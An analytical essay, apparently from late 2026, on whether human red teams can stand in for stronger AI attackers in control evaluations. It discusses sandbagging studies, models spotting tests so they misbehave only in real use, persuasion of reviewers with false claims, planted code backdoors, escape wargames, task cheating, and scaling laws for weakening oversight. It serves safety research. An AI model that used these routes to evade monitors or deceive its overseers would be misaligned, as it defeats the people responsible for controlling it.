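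Taylor and colleagues also caution that models with a password lock may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to pursue their own goals. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that successfully resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities, though fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered them. All three studies used models that researchers had taught to underperform and relied on good examples for their most dependable results. A superhuman attacker that holds back for its own reasons would be harder on both counts, and I would not expect a single demonstration to be enough.

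### Can the model recognise a test?

When a developer tells a model to play the attacker, the instructions make it obvious that this is a test. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, matters when the developer checks whether the model was trying. The developer might compare the model's hacking in the red team with its skill in what looks like ordinary security work, or leave a fake opportunity for harm and see whether the model takes it. Both checks are weaker if the model can recognize them as tests.

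Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

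A model that scores 0.89 still makes many mistakes, but it could misbehave only when it is most confident that it is in real use. Suppose its ratings of tests and of real use follow bell curves of equal width, and it sets its threshold so that it mistakes only 1 test in 100 for real use. It could then identify about 28% of real use with a score of 0.89, and about 9% with a score of 0.76. Either rate would give a model that runs all day many chances to misbehave with little risk of doing so in a test.

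Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the question outright. But they assume, without testing it, that the models answered honestly. A model could hide its awareness by deliberately underperforming on this measurement too.

Other researchers count how often models mention a test in their written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% over training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% over an OpenAI training run in September 2025. The two pairs of figures come from different tests, so they don't show that one company's models are more aware. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a related trend in o3 and newer models, which reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as capabilities training went on, even in games.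 These counts are a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

A model may also recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which awareness that models put into words had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% in how they complied with requests. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced alignment test results. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered its internal signs of awareness.

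The effect therefore seems real but uneven in today's models. That is mildly reassuring about today's tests but less so about control, because control measures have to be designed for a model that does act on what it notices.

### A stronger model

A stronger attacker would be more than skilled enough to stand in for the weaker model. If it tried hard and failed, the developer could be reasonably confident that the weaker model would fail too. The main exception is an attack that relies on something specific to the weaker model, such as a signal that only its own copies would recognise.

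The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to test it with. When a stronger one arrives, the developer will want to deploy that too. Using a stronger model as the attacker is therefore most useful for testing older models that remain in use, and for companies behind the frontier, if a competitor will let them use its model.

A stronger model is also harder to trust, because it may hold back for the same reasons as the untrusted model, and the developer is even less likely to notice. Using it could also be dangerous, since it gives a very capable system practice at defeating safeguards. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines require a safety analysis for attacks by frontier models. The red team needs its own safeguards, which must also be tested.

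The defenders may soon have the same problem. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most security work before long, including defending against other models. If related models both attack and defend, a week without successful attacks could mean either that the defences are good or that neither side is using its full ability.

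### How much can a red team's advantages make up for?

Red teams have advantages that can make up for much of their disadvantage in ability. A hostile model may lose everything if it is caught once, whereas a red team can fail repeatedly and try again. The red team can also read the monitor's instructions and test attacks on a copy. Developers can provide other help, as OpenAI did when it gave outside testers access to early versions of GPT-5.

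The value of repeated tries is easy to calculate if the tries are independent. Suppose the model's attacks succeed with probability *p* and the red team's with a smaller probability *q*. For the red team to be as likely to succeed at least once as the model is in a single attempt, it needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

tries. If the model succeeds half the time and the red team once in 1,000, *n* is about 693. A determined company could afford that. It would then have to judge the safeguard by the red team's best attack, not its average one.

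By the same formula, OpenAI's human testers, who succeeded 13% of the time, would need about 13 independent tries at each scenario to match GPT-Red's 84%. But this assumes that they had a 13% chance in every scenario. If they could instead always break 13% of the scenarios and never the rest, more tries wouldn't help. We can't tell from the success rate alone which case holds, or whether people given more tries could stand in for a better attacker. Probably some scenarios just need more tries, while others need an idea the testers would never have.

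Telling the red team how the defences work may help it a lot, because it no longer has to guess what the monitor will notice. But once the red team has read everything, the developer has no more information to give it, while the next model can still be more capable than the last. A model working inside the company might also learn much of the same information on the job, especially if it helps maintain the monitoring software.

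How far a red team's advantages can make up for a model's greater capability depends heavily on the safeguard. Experts with full knowledge and many tries may come close to the best possible attack on a simple barrier, so a smarter attacker would gain little. But when a monitor has to judge complicated work, the best attack people can find may be much weaker than the best one that exists.

A developer could try to measure the gap between its red team and its models by rerunning the previous year's control evaluation with each new model as the attacker. It would then count the extra hours, tries and hints the old red team needed to find the same attacks. If the extra help grew slowly from one model to the next, the developer would have some basis for saying how capable a model its red team could stand in for. If the old red team couldn't find some of the attacks with any amount of help, the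 developer would know that people were no longer an adequate substitute for the model in testing that safeguard, but it would learn this a year after the original evaluation.

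## In which relevant skills do models already match or pass people?

In 2026 AI models took over simulated company networks and out-argued champion debaters, but experts firmly rejected the papers that models wrote when asked to do original AI research. A developer choosing a red team has to know how models compare with people at the skills an attack would use, such as breaking into computers, carrying out long plans, persuading reviewers and solving technical problems. It also matters which people the models are compared with, because a model that outperforms the average office worker may still do worse than a team of specialists.

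### Breaking into computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests of an Anthropic model in April 2026. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

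By May the AI Security Institute had a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second network, which no earlier model had managed, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, luck alone could explain the rise from three successes to six on the first network, but success on the second makes a real improvement more likely. The model's name hadn't changed, so a developer who had run a control evaluation in April could easily have assumed in May that the evaluation was still valid.

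Models have also improved quickly on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which an attacker finds a hidden piece of data by exploiting a weakness in a system. No model could complete the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

The human side of the comparison is less certain, because the 20 hours are an estimate and there is no figure for how often a specialist would finish the network in that time. Still, the results show that a model can, more often than not, do two or three days of a specialist's work on a target like this one.

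But the networks were easy targets, because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. This matters a great deal for control, since a model trying to get past a monitor has to avoid attention and might succeed much less often as a result. The institute said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it is now building test networks with active defences.

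### Long tasks

An attack on good safeguards may take many steps, so it matters how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this with a "time horizon", the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. METR pays people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

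The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The figure describes how hard the tasks are for people. The model usually works several times faster than people do on tasks it completes.

The people in METR's comparison have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR likens them to new hires or freelancers and says that professionals who already know a project would probably be faster. A red team that has studied a company's safeguards for weeks is much better prepared, so a model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily match 16 hours of the red team's work.

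A 50% success rate is also low for many purposes. Horizons at 80% are always shorter, because models succeed less often as tasks get longer. How much shorter depends on the steepness of the curve. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. If *h* is its 50% horizon, its chance *P* of completing a task of length *t* is then given by

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{h}{t}.$$

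An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

Even if one mistake were enough to expose a hostile model, it might not be limited to short attacks, because a model's failures aren't spread evenly over tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model could tell which tasks it always completes, it could choose a long attack of that kind and run little risk of failure.

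### Persuasion

If a model under control deals with people who can approve its actions, it might talk them into approving a harmful one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive models and people were in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

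The models shifted opinion more than every group of people they faced. On a 100-point scale, they beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had each done about eight hours of paid research, and were competing for a £1,000 top prize. Some of them returned after another eight hours spent practising with the model that had beaten them, during which they could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

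The model's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed. Debaters typically wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds, whereas the models wrote 294 words in under a second. The model had apparently been winning by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits, compared with 12 under them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly any more likely to feel deceived when more of what they read was false.

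The advantage extended to persuading people to give money, at least in small amounts. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by just under 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

Participants in these studies were online volunteers discussing public policy or charity, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. A security reviewer who expects deception may be harder to persuade. The models' effect on opinions also faded, from about 13 points to 2 after five to ten months. That doesn't help much with control, because a reviewer only has to stay persuaded long enough to approve the action.

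### Mathematics

In mathematics, a model has reportedly helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

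The proof has passed every formal check so far. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified it the next day, using several independent checking programs. They also confirmed that it proves the hypothesis itself, not an easier statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran his own checks and found no hidden assumptions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November and in December had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

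Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond Alpöge's own command of the mathematics, so the project doesn't show what Claude can do alone. Anthropic says an earlier attempt by Claude produced a new result but didn't settle the hypothesis. One success is also too few to estimate a success rate. It does show that a model guided by an expert can produce a very long technical argument that no person had found.

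James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, pointed out that nobody yet fully understands the proof. People can still be confident that it is correct, because a much simpler program can check every step. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof in case the original files contained malicious code. This is about as good as oversight of a more capable system gets, but it relies on an exact statement of what the model had to prove. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmless change to a company's monitoring software.

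### Open-ended research

Models do much worse when nobody can specify success in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. To write a paper on each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

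The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every technical fault without help. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. A developer who relies on a model being weak at some part of an attack could easily make the same kind of mistake. Strength in engineering also fits Anthropic's statement, which Business Standard reports, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. (That figure measures how much code Claude wrote, not how hard it was to write.)

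The agents' main weakness was judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't show whether the ideas would work. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

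This evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The comparison was also unequal, since the original authors had spent months on their questions. But when GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, repeated one of the projects, it went wrong in nearly all the same ways. According to Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report found in February that models were less reliable on projects with many steps.

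An attacker that sticks to its first plan and can't tell when the plan has failed should be easier to stop. How much this protects a developer probably depends on the attack. An attacker breaking into a network quickly learns whether each step worked, so poor judgment may not matter much. Quietly corrupting a company's safety research for months gives an attacker little feedback, which makes it closer to the tasks the agents failed at.

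### Why the tests run out

Researchers need tasks that a model fails to find the length of task at which it starts to fail. The AI Security Institute has only six cyber tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though the institute had set a fairly low cap on how much text it could process. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. METR has a similar problem and considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

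Longer tasks would help, but timing five experts on one 40-hour task takes five working weeks of expert time. Longer tasks may also not stay useful for long. In February the institute estimated that the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, tasks four times as long would keep a test useful for about nine more months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend.

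Even an unlimited budget wouldn't fully fix the human baseline, because researchers can time people only on tasks that people complete. A test made of such tasks can show that a model has caught up with the experts, but once the model completes nearly all the tasks, the test can't show how far it has surpassed the experts. Researchers need to know the size of that gap to judge whether people can stand in for a superhuman attacker.

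Scores also depend on how testers count cheating, in which a model gets a task marked as complete without doing it as intended. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol from the same data. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

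Counting cheating as failure is useful to an employer who wants to know what work the model can do, but less useful for assessing control, because a model that cheats successfully has found a way around a check that somebody else designed. The 270-hour figure doesn't measure skill at evading oversight, since the checks in a capability test may be much weaker than a company's monitors. But a developer who looked only at the 11.3-hour figure would ignore some of the most relevant evidence.

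Public scores may also understate what the models that most need controlling can do. Business Standard, citing a November 2026 Axios report, says that some unreleased models are far more capable than public ones. The claim comes from unnamed sources, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis also involved an internal model. Developers use such models within their companies before outsiders can test them.

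### Where human experts are still a match

People seem to be better attackers than models when an attack depends on choosing a good plan and abandoning a bad one. The evidence is thin and dates from the middle of 2026, so developers should retest this with each new model. People can also match current models at breaking into a single small network if they have several days. But they can't match thousands of copies of a model each trying a different way in, unless safeguards limit the number of attempts.

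Human experts can no longer plausibly match a model that can send reviewers long messages instantly. A human red team typing at normal speed would make the reviewers look more resistant than they are. Skilled people might still be adequate if the developer limits the model's messages to human length and pace. A developer also shouldn't rely on people alone to find attacks that depend on very long technical arguments, because a model has helped find such an argument that mathematicians had missed for more than 150 years.

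The published tests don't measure how well models attack without being noticed, the skill a red team most needs to match, so it is not yet clear whether models match or pass people at it.

For now, the strongest red team is probably one in which people choose the plans and a capable model carries them out. A hostile model would have to rely on its own judgment, so this team could have an advantage over it even if the two were equally good at everything else. That advantage would disappear once models could recognise a failing plan as well as people can.

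## How fast does oversight weaken as the capability gap grows?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how an overseer's chance of success falls as the capability gap between it and the model it oversees grows. The estimates come from four games in which models of different strengths competed, with one trying to get past the other's oversight. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would succeed between 9% and 14% of the time in three of the games, and slightly more than half the time in the fourth.

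These percentages are projections from models that are now old, and no overseer in the experiments was 400 points behind. The reasoning behind the percentages is more useful than the numbers, because it separates how much better a model is overall from how much better it is at beating one particular safeguard.

### How the ratings work

Engels and colleagues measure ability with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the overseer has a rating of $E_G$ and the attacker has a rating of $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

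$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

The letters stand for "Guard" and "Houdini", the paper's names for the overseer and its opponent. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. This falls to 36% when the overseer is 100 points behind, 24% at 200 points, and about 9% at 400.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) gives a player's rating as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the player's strength. Each additional 400 points therefore means ten times the strength and ten times the odds of winning.

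When a safeguard starts out very good, its early weakening is hard to notice. Suppose a monitor misses one attack in 10,000. If the attacker gains 400 points at this game and the monitor stays the same, the monitor misses about one in 1,000. After another 400 points it misses one in 100, then one in 11, then half. A developer who checked only whether the monitor usually worked would notice almost nothing while the miss rate rose a hundredfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

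### General ability and skill at one task

A model that improves overall doesn't improve equally at everything, so Engels and colleagues give each model separate ratings for general ability and for skill at the game in question. They expect skill to go through three phases as general ability *g* rises:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha\,(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

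A player with general ability below $g_1$ can't really play the game, like a toddler at chess. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. Above $g_2$, extra ability adds no skill because there is nothing left to learn, as for a perfect player of noughts and crosses.

They checked this on a counting game in which players take turns to raise a total by between one and four, and whoever says "21" wins. Various models wrote programs that played the game against one another. Whoever reaches 16 can always win, because any move the opponent makes leaves the total within reach of 21. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1. The results roughly fitted the three phases, and skill levelled off once models had found this strategy.

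A developer would like attackers to plateau early, as they probably would against a simple barrier such as an unplugged network cable. If attackers don't plateau, how fast oversight weakens depends on $\alpha$, the slope of the attacker's curve. The table shows an attacker improving against a fixed overseer that beats an equally capable attacker 76% of the time (a 200-point advantage in the game).

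| Attacker's lead in general ability | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 200 | 64% | 50% | 24% |
| 400 | 50% | 24% | 3% |
| 800 | 24% | 3% | 0.03% |

When the model leads by 400 points, the overseer has an even chance of success in one column and almost no chance in another. So a developer who knows only how much more capable the new model is overall can't tell how much weaker its oversight has become.

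### Four games

Engels and colleagues used 14 models, from small open ones to a version of GPT-4o, and ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Google's Gemini Pro scored 1131, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, released about 14 months later, scored 1356. At that pace, a trusted model 400 points behind the frontier would be about two years old.

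| Game | Overseer's aim | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters stay flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | Both improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
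| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseers improve, attackers stay mostly flat | 9.4% |

At a 400-point gap, the judge in Debate does little better than picking a side at random, which would be right half the time. That high baseline makes Debate look more successful than the other games, where a player who acted at random would almost never win.

The 10% estimate for planted flaws depends on attackers continuing to improve beyond the range that Engels and colleagues tested, because even the strongest attackers won only about half of their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers more often produced a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker attackers. This is mildly reassuring about the models of early 2025, which may have been too weak at concealment for differences between them to show,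 but it gives little reason to expect that later models won't learn to hide the flaws they plant.

### Overseeing in steps

A developer could try to oversee a much stronger model through a chain of intermediate models. The trusted model would check a slightly stronger one, which would become the next overseer if it passed, and so on up the chain. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Adding steps narrows the gap each overseer faces, but it also adds chances to fail, because every step has to succeed.

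Suppose both slopes are 1, so that a point of general ability is worth a point of skill to either side. The final attacker is 500 points more capable overall than the first overseer but only 300 points better at the game. An overseer therefore has a 200-point advantage over an attacker of equal general ability. If the developer splits the climb into *n* equal steps, the attacker's lead at each one is 500/*n* − 200, and the chance that every step succeeds is

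$$P(n)=\left(1+10^{(500/n-200)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

| Steps | Attacker's lead at each step | Chance of success per step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are slightly better than any other number here. With three, the overseer is slightly more likely to win each game than lose it, but winning all three is still less likely than winning two games in which it is at a slight disadvantage. With very many steps, the capability gap at each step almost disappears, but the overseer still loses 24% of games against an equal, so its chance of winning them all falls towards zero.

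Steps help much more when the overseer has a large advantage over an attacker of equal ability. Engels and colleagues found cases in which adding steps raised the overseer's chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. In games that strongly favour the overseer, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of general ability. If the attacker has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best, because intermediate overseers only add games that the attacker is likely to win.

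Overseeing in several steps lets a good safeguard cover a larger capability gap, but it can't bring a mediocre one up to a level of safety that a developer might accept. To oversee the same 500-point gap with 99% success in one step, an overseer would need an advantage of about 1,300 points over an equally capable attacker. With three steps it would need about 1,160, which still means winning nearly 800 games against equally capable attackers for every one it lost.

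Before promoting a model from overseen to overseer, the developer also needs evidence that the model is aligned. Catching the model's attacks prevents harm but doesn't provide that evidence. Training may supply some of it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reports that Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that strong models could learn usefully from weaker models' supervision on some tasks but not all, and that doing this in stages strengthened the effect. But a model that learned what its supervisor wanted could still be a schemer. A company that uses its newest model as a monitor has in effect already promoted it, whether or not the company has this evidence.

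### The half-life of control

Even a good chance of success wears down when a developer has to take it again with each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues borrow the idea of a half-life from radioactive decay. If each generation brings a probability *p* of losing control permanently, and a new generation arrives every $\tau$ years, the chance of still having control after *t* years is $(1-p)^{t/\tau}$. It falls to one half after

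$$t_{1/2}=\tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

years. With a 10% risk per generation and one generation a year, the half-life is 6.6 years. With a generation every four months it is 2.2 years. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American standard for nuclear reactors that requires the chance of core damage to stay below one in 10,000 per year. A risk that low would give a half-life of about 6,900 years.

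The faster schedule is worse only if each generation stays equally risky. If a company split the same year's progress into three smaller releases, each would create a smaller gap to oversee, and the risk per release might well fall. The 2.2-year figure better describes a world where progress itself has become three times as fast.

A constant *p* may also be too optimistic. If the risk started at 1% and doubled with each generation, the chance of keeping control would fall to 49% after six generations. If the risk stayed at 1%, that chance would take 69 generations to fall below 50%. Better safeguards could instead reduce the risk over time. The formula applies only to failures that can't be undone. If a company catches an escaped model and shuts it down, it can try again with better safeguards.

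### How much weight can the numbers bear?

The models in the experiments scored between 1103 and 1377 on Chatbot Arena, so the widest possible gap between an attacker and an overseer was 274 points. To estimate results for a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines, assuming that skill wouldn't level off. Their theory predicts that it eventually will, but not when. Oversight at that gap would work better than estimated if attackers level off first, and worse if overseers do.

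Chatbot votes are also an imperfect measure of general ability, because people may prefer a friendly or well-formatted answer to a cleverer one. Engels and colleagues suspect that something similar explains some irregular results among the weaker models in the counting game. If the ratings reflect style as well as ability, a 400-point gap doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in the skills that matter for control.

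The attackers were hostile only because Engels and colleagues told them to be. They would have preferred to train the attackers to behave adversarially, but couldn't do so with many commercial models. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the war game so often that it was excluded. The researchers also point out that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

Role-play may explain why stronger attackers did no better in that game. Another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. If the narrator couldn't tell a brilliant plan from a mediocre one, stronger attackers would have had no advantage. Engels and colleagues suspected a problem and changed the rules to try to make stronger attackers do better, but the results hardly changed. It would be rash to conclude from this game that greater ability doesn't help a model escape.

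The flat line in debate is less suspicious because both debaters are trying to persuade the same judge, so when both improve, their efforts tend to cancel out. This holds only while they are real opponents, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Finally, the chances multiply only if the steps are independent. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 43% of the time, which gives 18% for both. If the same conditions made both overseers succeed or both fail, the chance would be 43%. If one succeeded only when the other failed, it would be zero. Shared weaknesses can therefore help when every step must succeed, although they hurt layered safeguards, where one success is enough to stop an attack.

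None of the games included the other measures a developer would use, such as limits on access or people who investigate alarms, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often control would fail in a real company. Nobody appears to have repeated all four games with the far stronger models of 2026, or with capability gaps as large as the ones that matter. The advice to measure two things for each safeguard should still apply: which side wins when both are equally capable, and which side's skill rises faster.

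### Can weak judges use strong advice?

Other researchers have tested whether a weak overseer can do better with help from strong models. Early results were promising. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable model answered hard questions much better than either the people or the model did alone. But that model made mistakes without trying to mislead anyone.

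Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Weaker models judged arguments by Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the time, on nine sets of two-answer questions. In a "debate", two copies of Gemini argued for opposite answers. In a "consultancy", one copy argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question that copy.

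Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but its advantage over a judge answering alone, the more telling comparison, was less consistent. On questions about an article that only the debaters could read, debate helped every judge but the weakest, though letting the judge read the article helped more. When judge and debaters had the same information, the weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one, and the two mid-strength judges gained little or nothing. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, a much smaller effect than earlier studies had found.

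The results for a lone adviser are worse for control. When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, it convinced judges of wrong answers as easily as correct ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger lone advisers and became less accurate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors with human judges arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A reviewer who asks an untrusted model to explain its own suspicious code is in much the same position as these judges.

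*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In the baseline, the judge heard only from the proposer. The table's last column gives the change in a score out of 100 that counts right and wrong answers equally. The Elo gaps come from treating each problem as an opponent of fixed strength, so they aren't comparable with Chatbot Arena gaps.

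| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gap in Elo points | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 430 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 230 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | 95 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 70 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 65 | +1.4 |

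The critic helped with the two widest gaps and one of the narrowest, and the small changes in the third and fifth rows could easily be chance. (With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the fourth row shrank to 7.3 points.) So the size of the gap didn't determine whether the critic was useful. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The gpt-oss judge mostly summarised them. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

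Elasky and colleagues say that, with five pairings, this is more a hypothesis than a law. It is still useful because a developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic. They also found that further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement, so a single critique can replace a debate and requires less computation.

This result may not carry over to control, because the critic was a copy of the model under review and was free to give its honest opinion. A hostile model's copy might approve its work regardless. Theorists have proved guarantees for some forms of debate against dishonest debaters, but only under idealised assumptions. The capability gap matters much less if the model cooperates. In one experiment in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an overseer that chose at random among actions without immediate danger prevented every violation. This worked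 because the agent had learned to ask for help near hazards, which an untrusted model might never do.

### What a rook is worth

A less skilled overseer may have other advantages, such as more time or control over what the attacker can use. Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts without some of its pieces, shows how much such advantages can help. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which the chess program Leela played quickly against club players and masters who had at least 90 minutes each. In the 31 games it started without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166.

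Counting draws as half, Leela scored 22 points to its opponents' 9. By the Elo formula, it was about 155 points stronger than them, which gives it a rating of 2321 without the rook. The project's estimate of the rating an opponent needs for an even match is a little higher, at about 2400. No human has ever reached 2900 in classical chess, and nobody would now expect the world champion to beat a top program that plays without a handicap. So removing the rook lowered the rating a person needs for an even match by at least 500 points, and probably far more.

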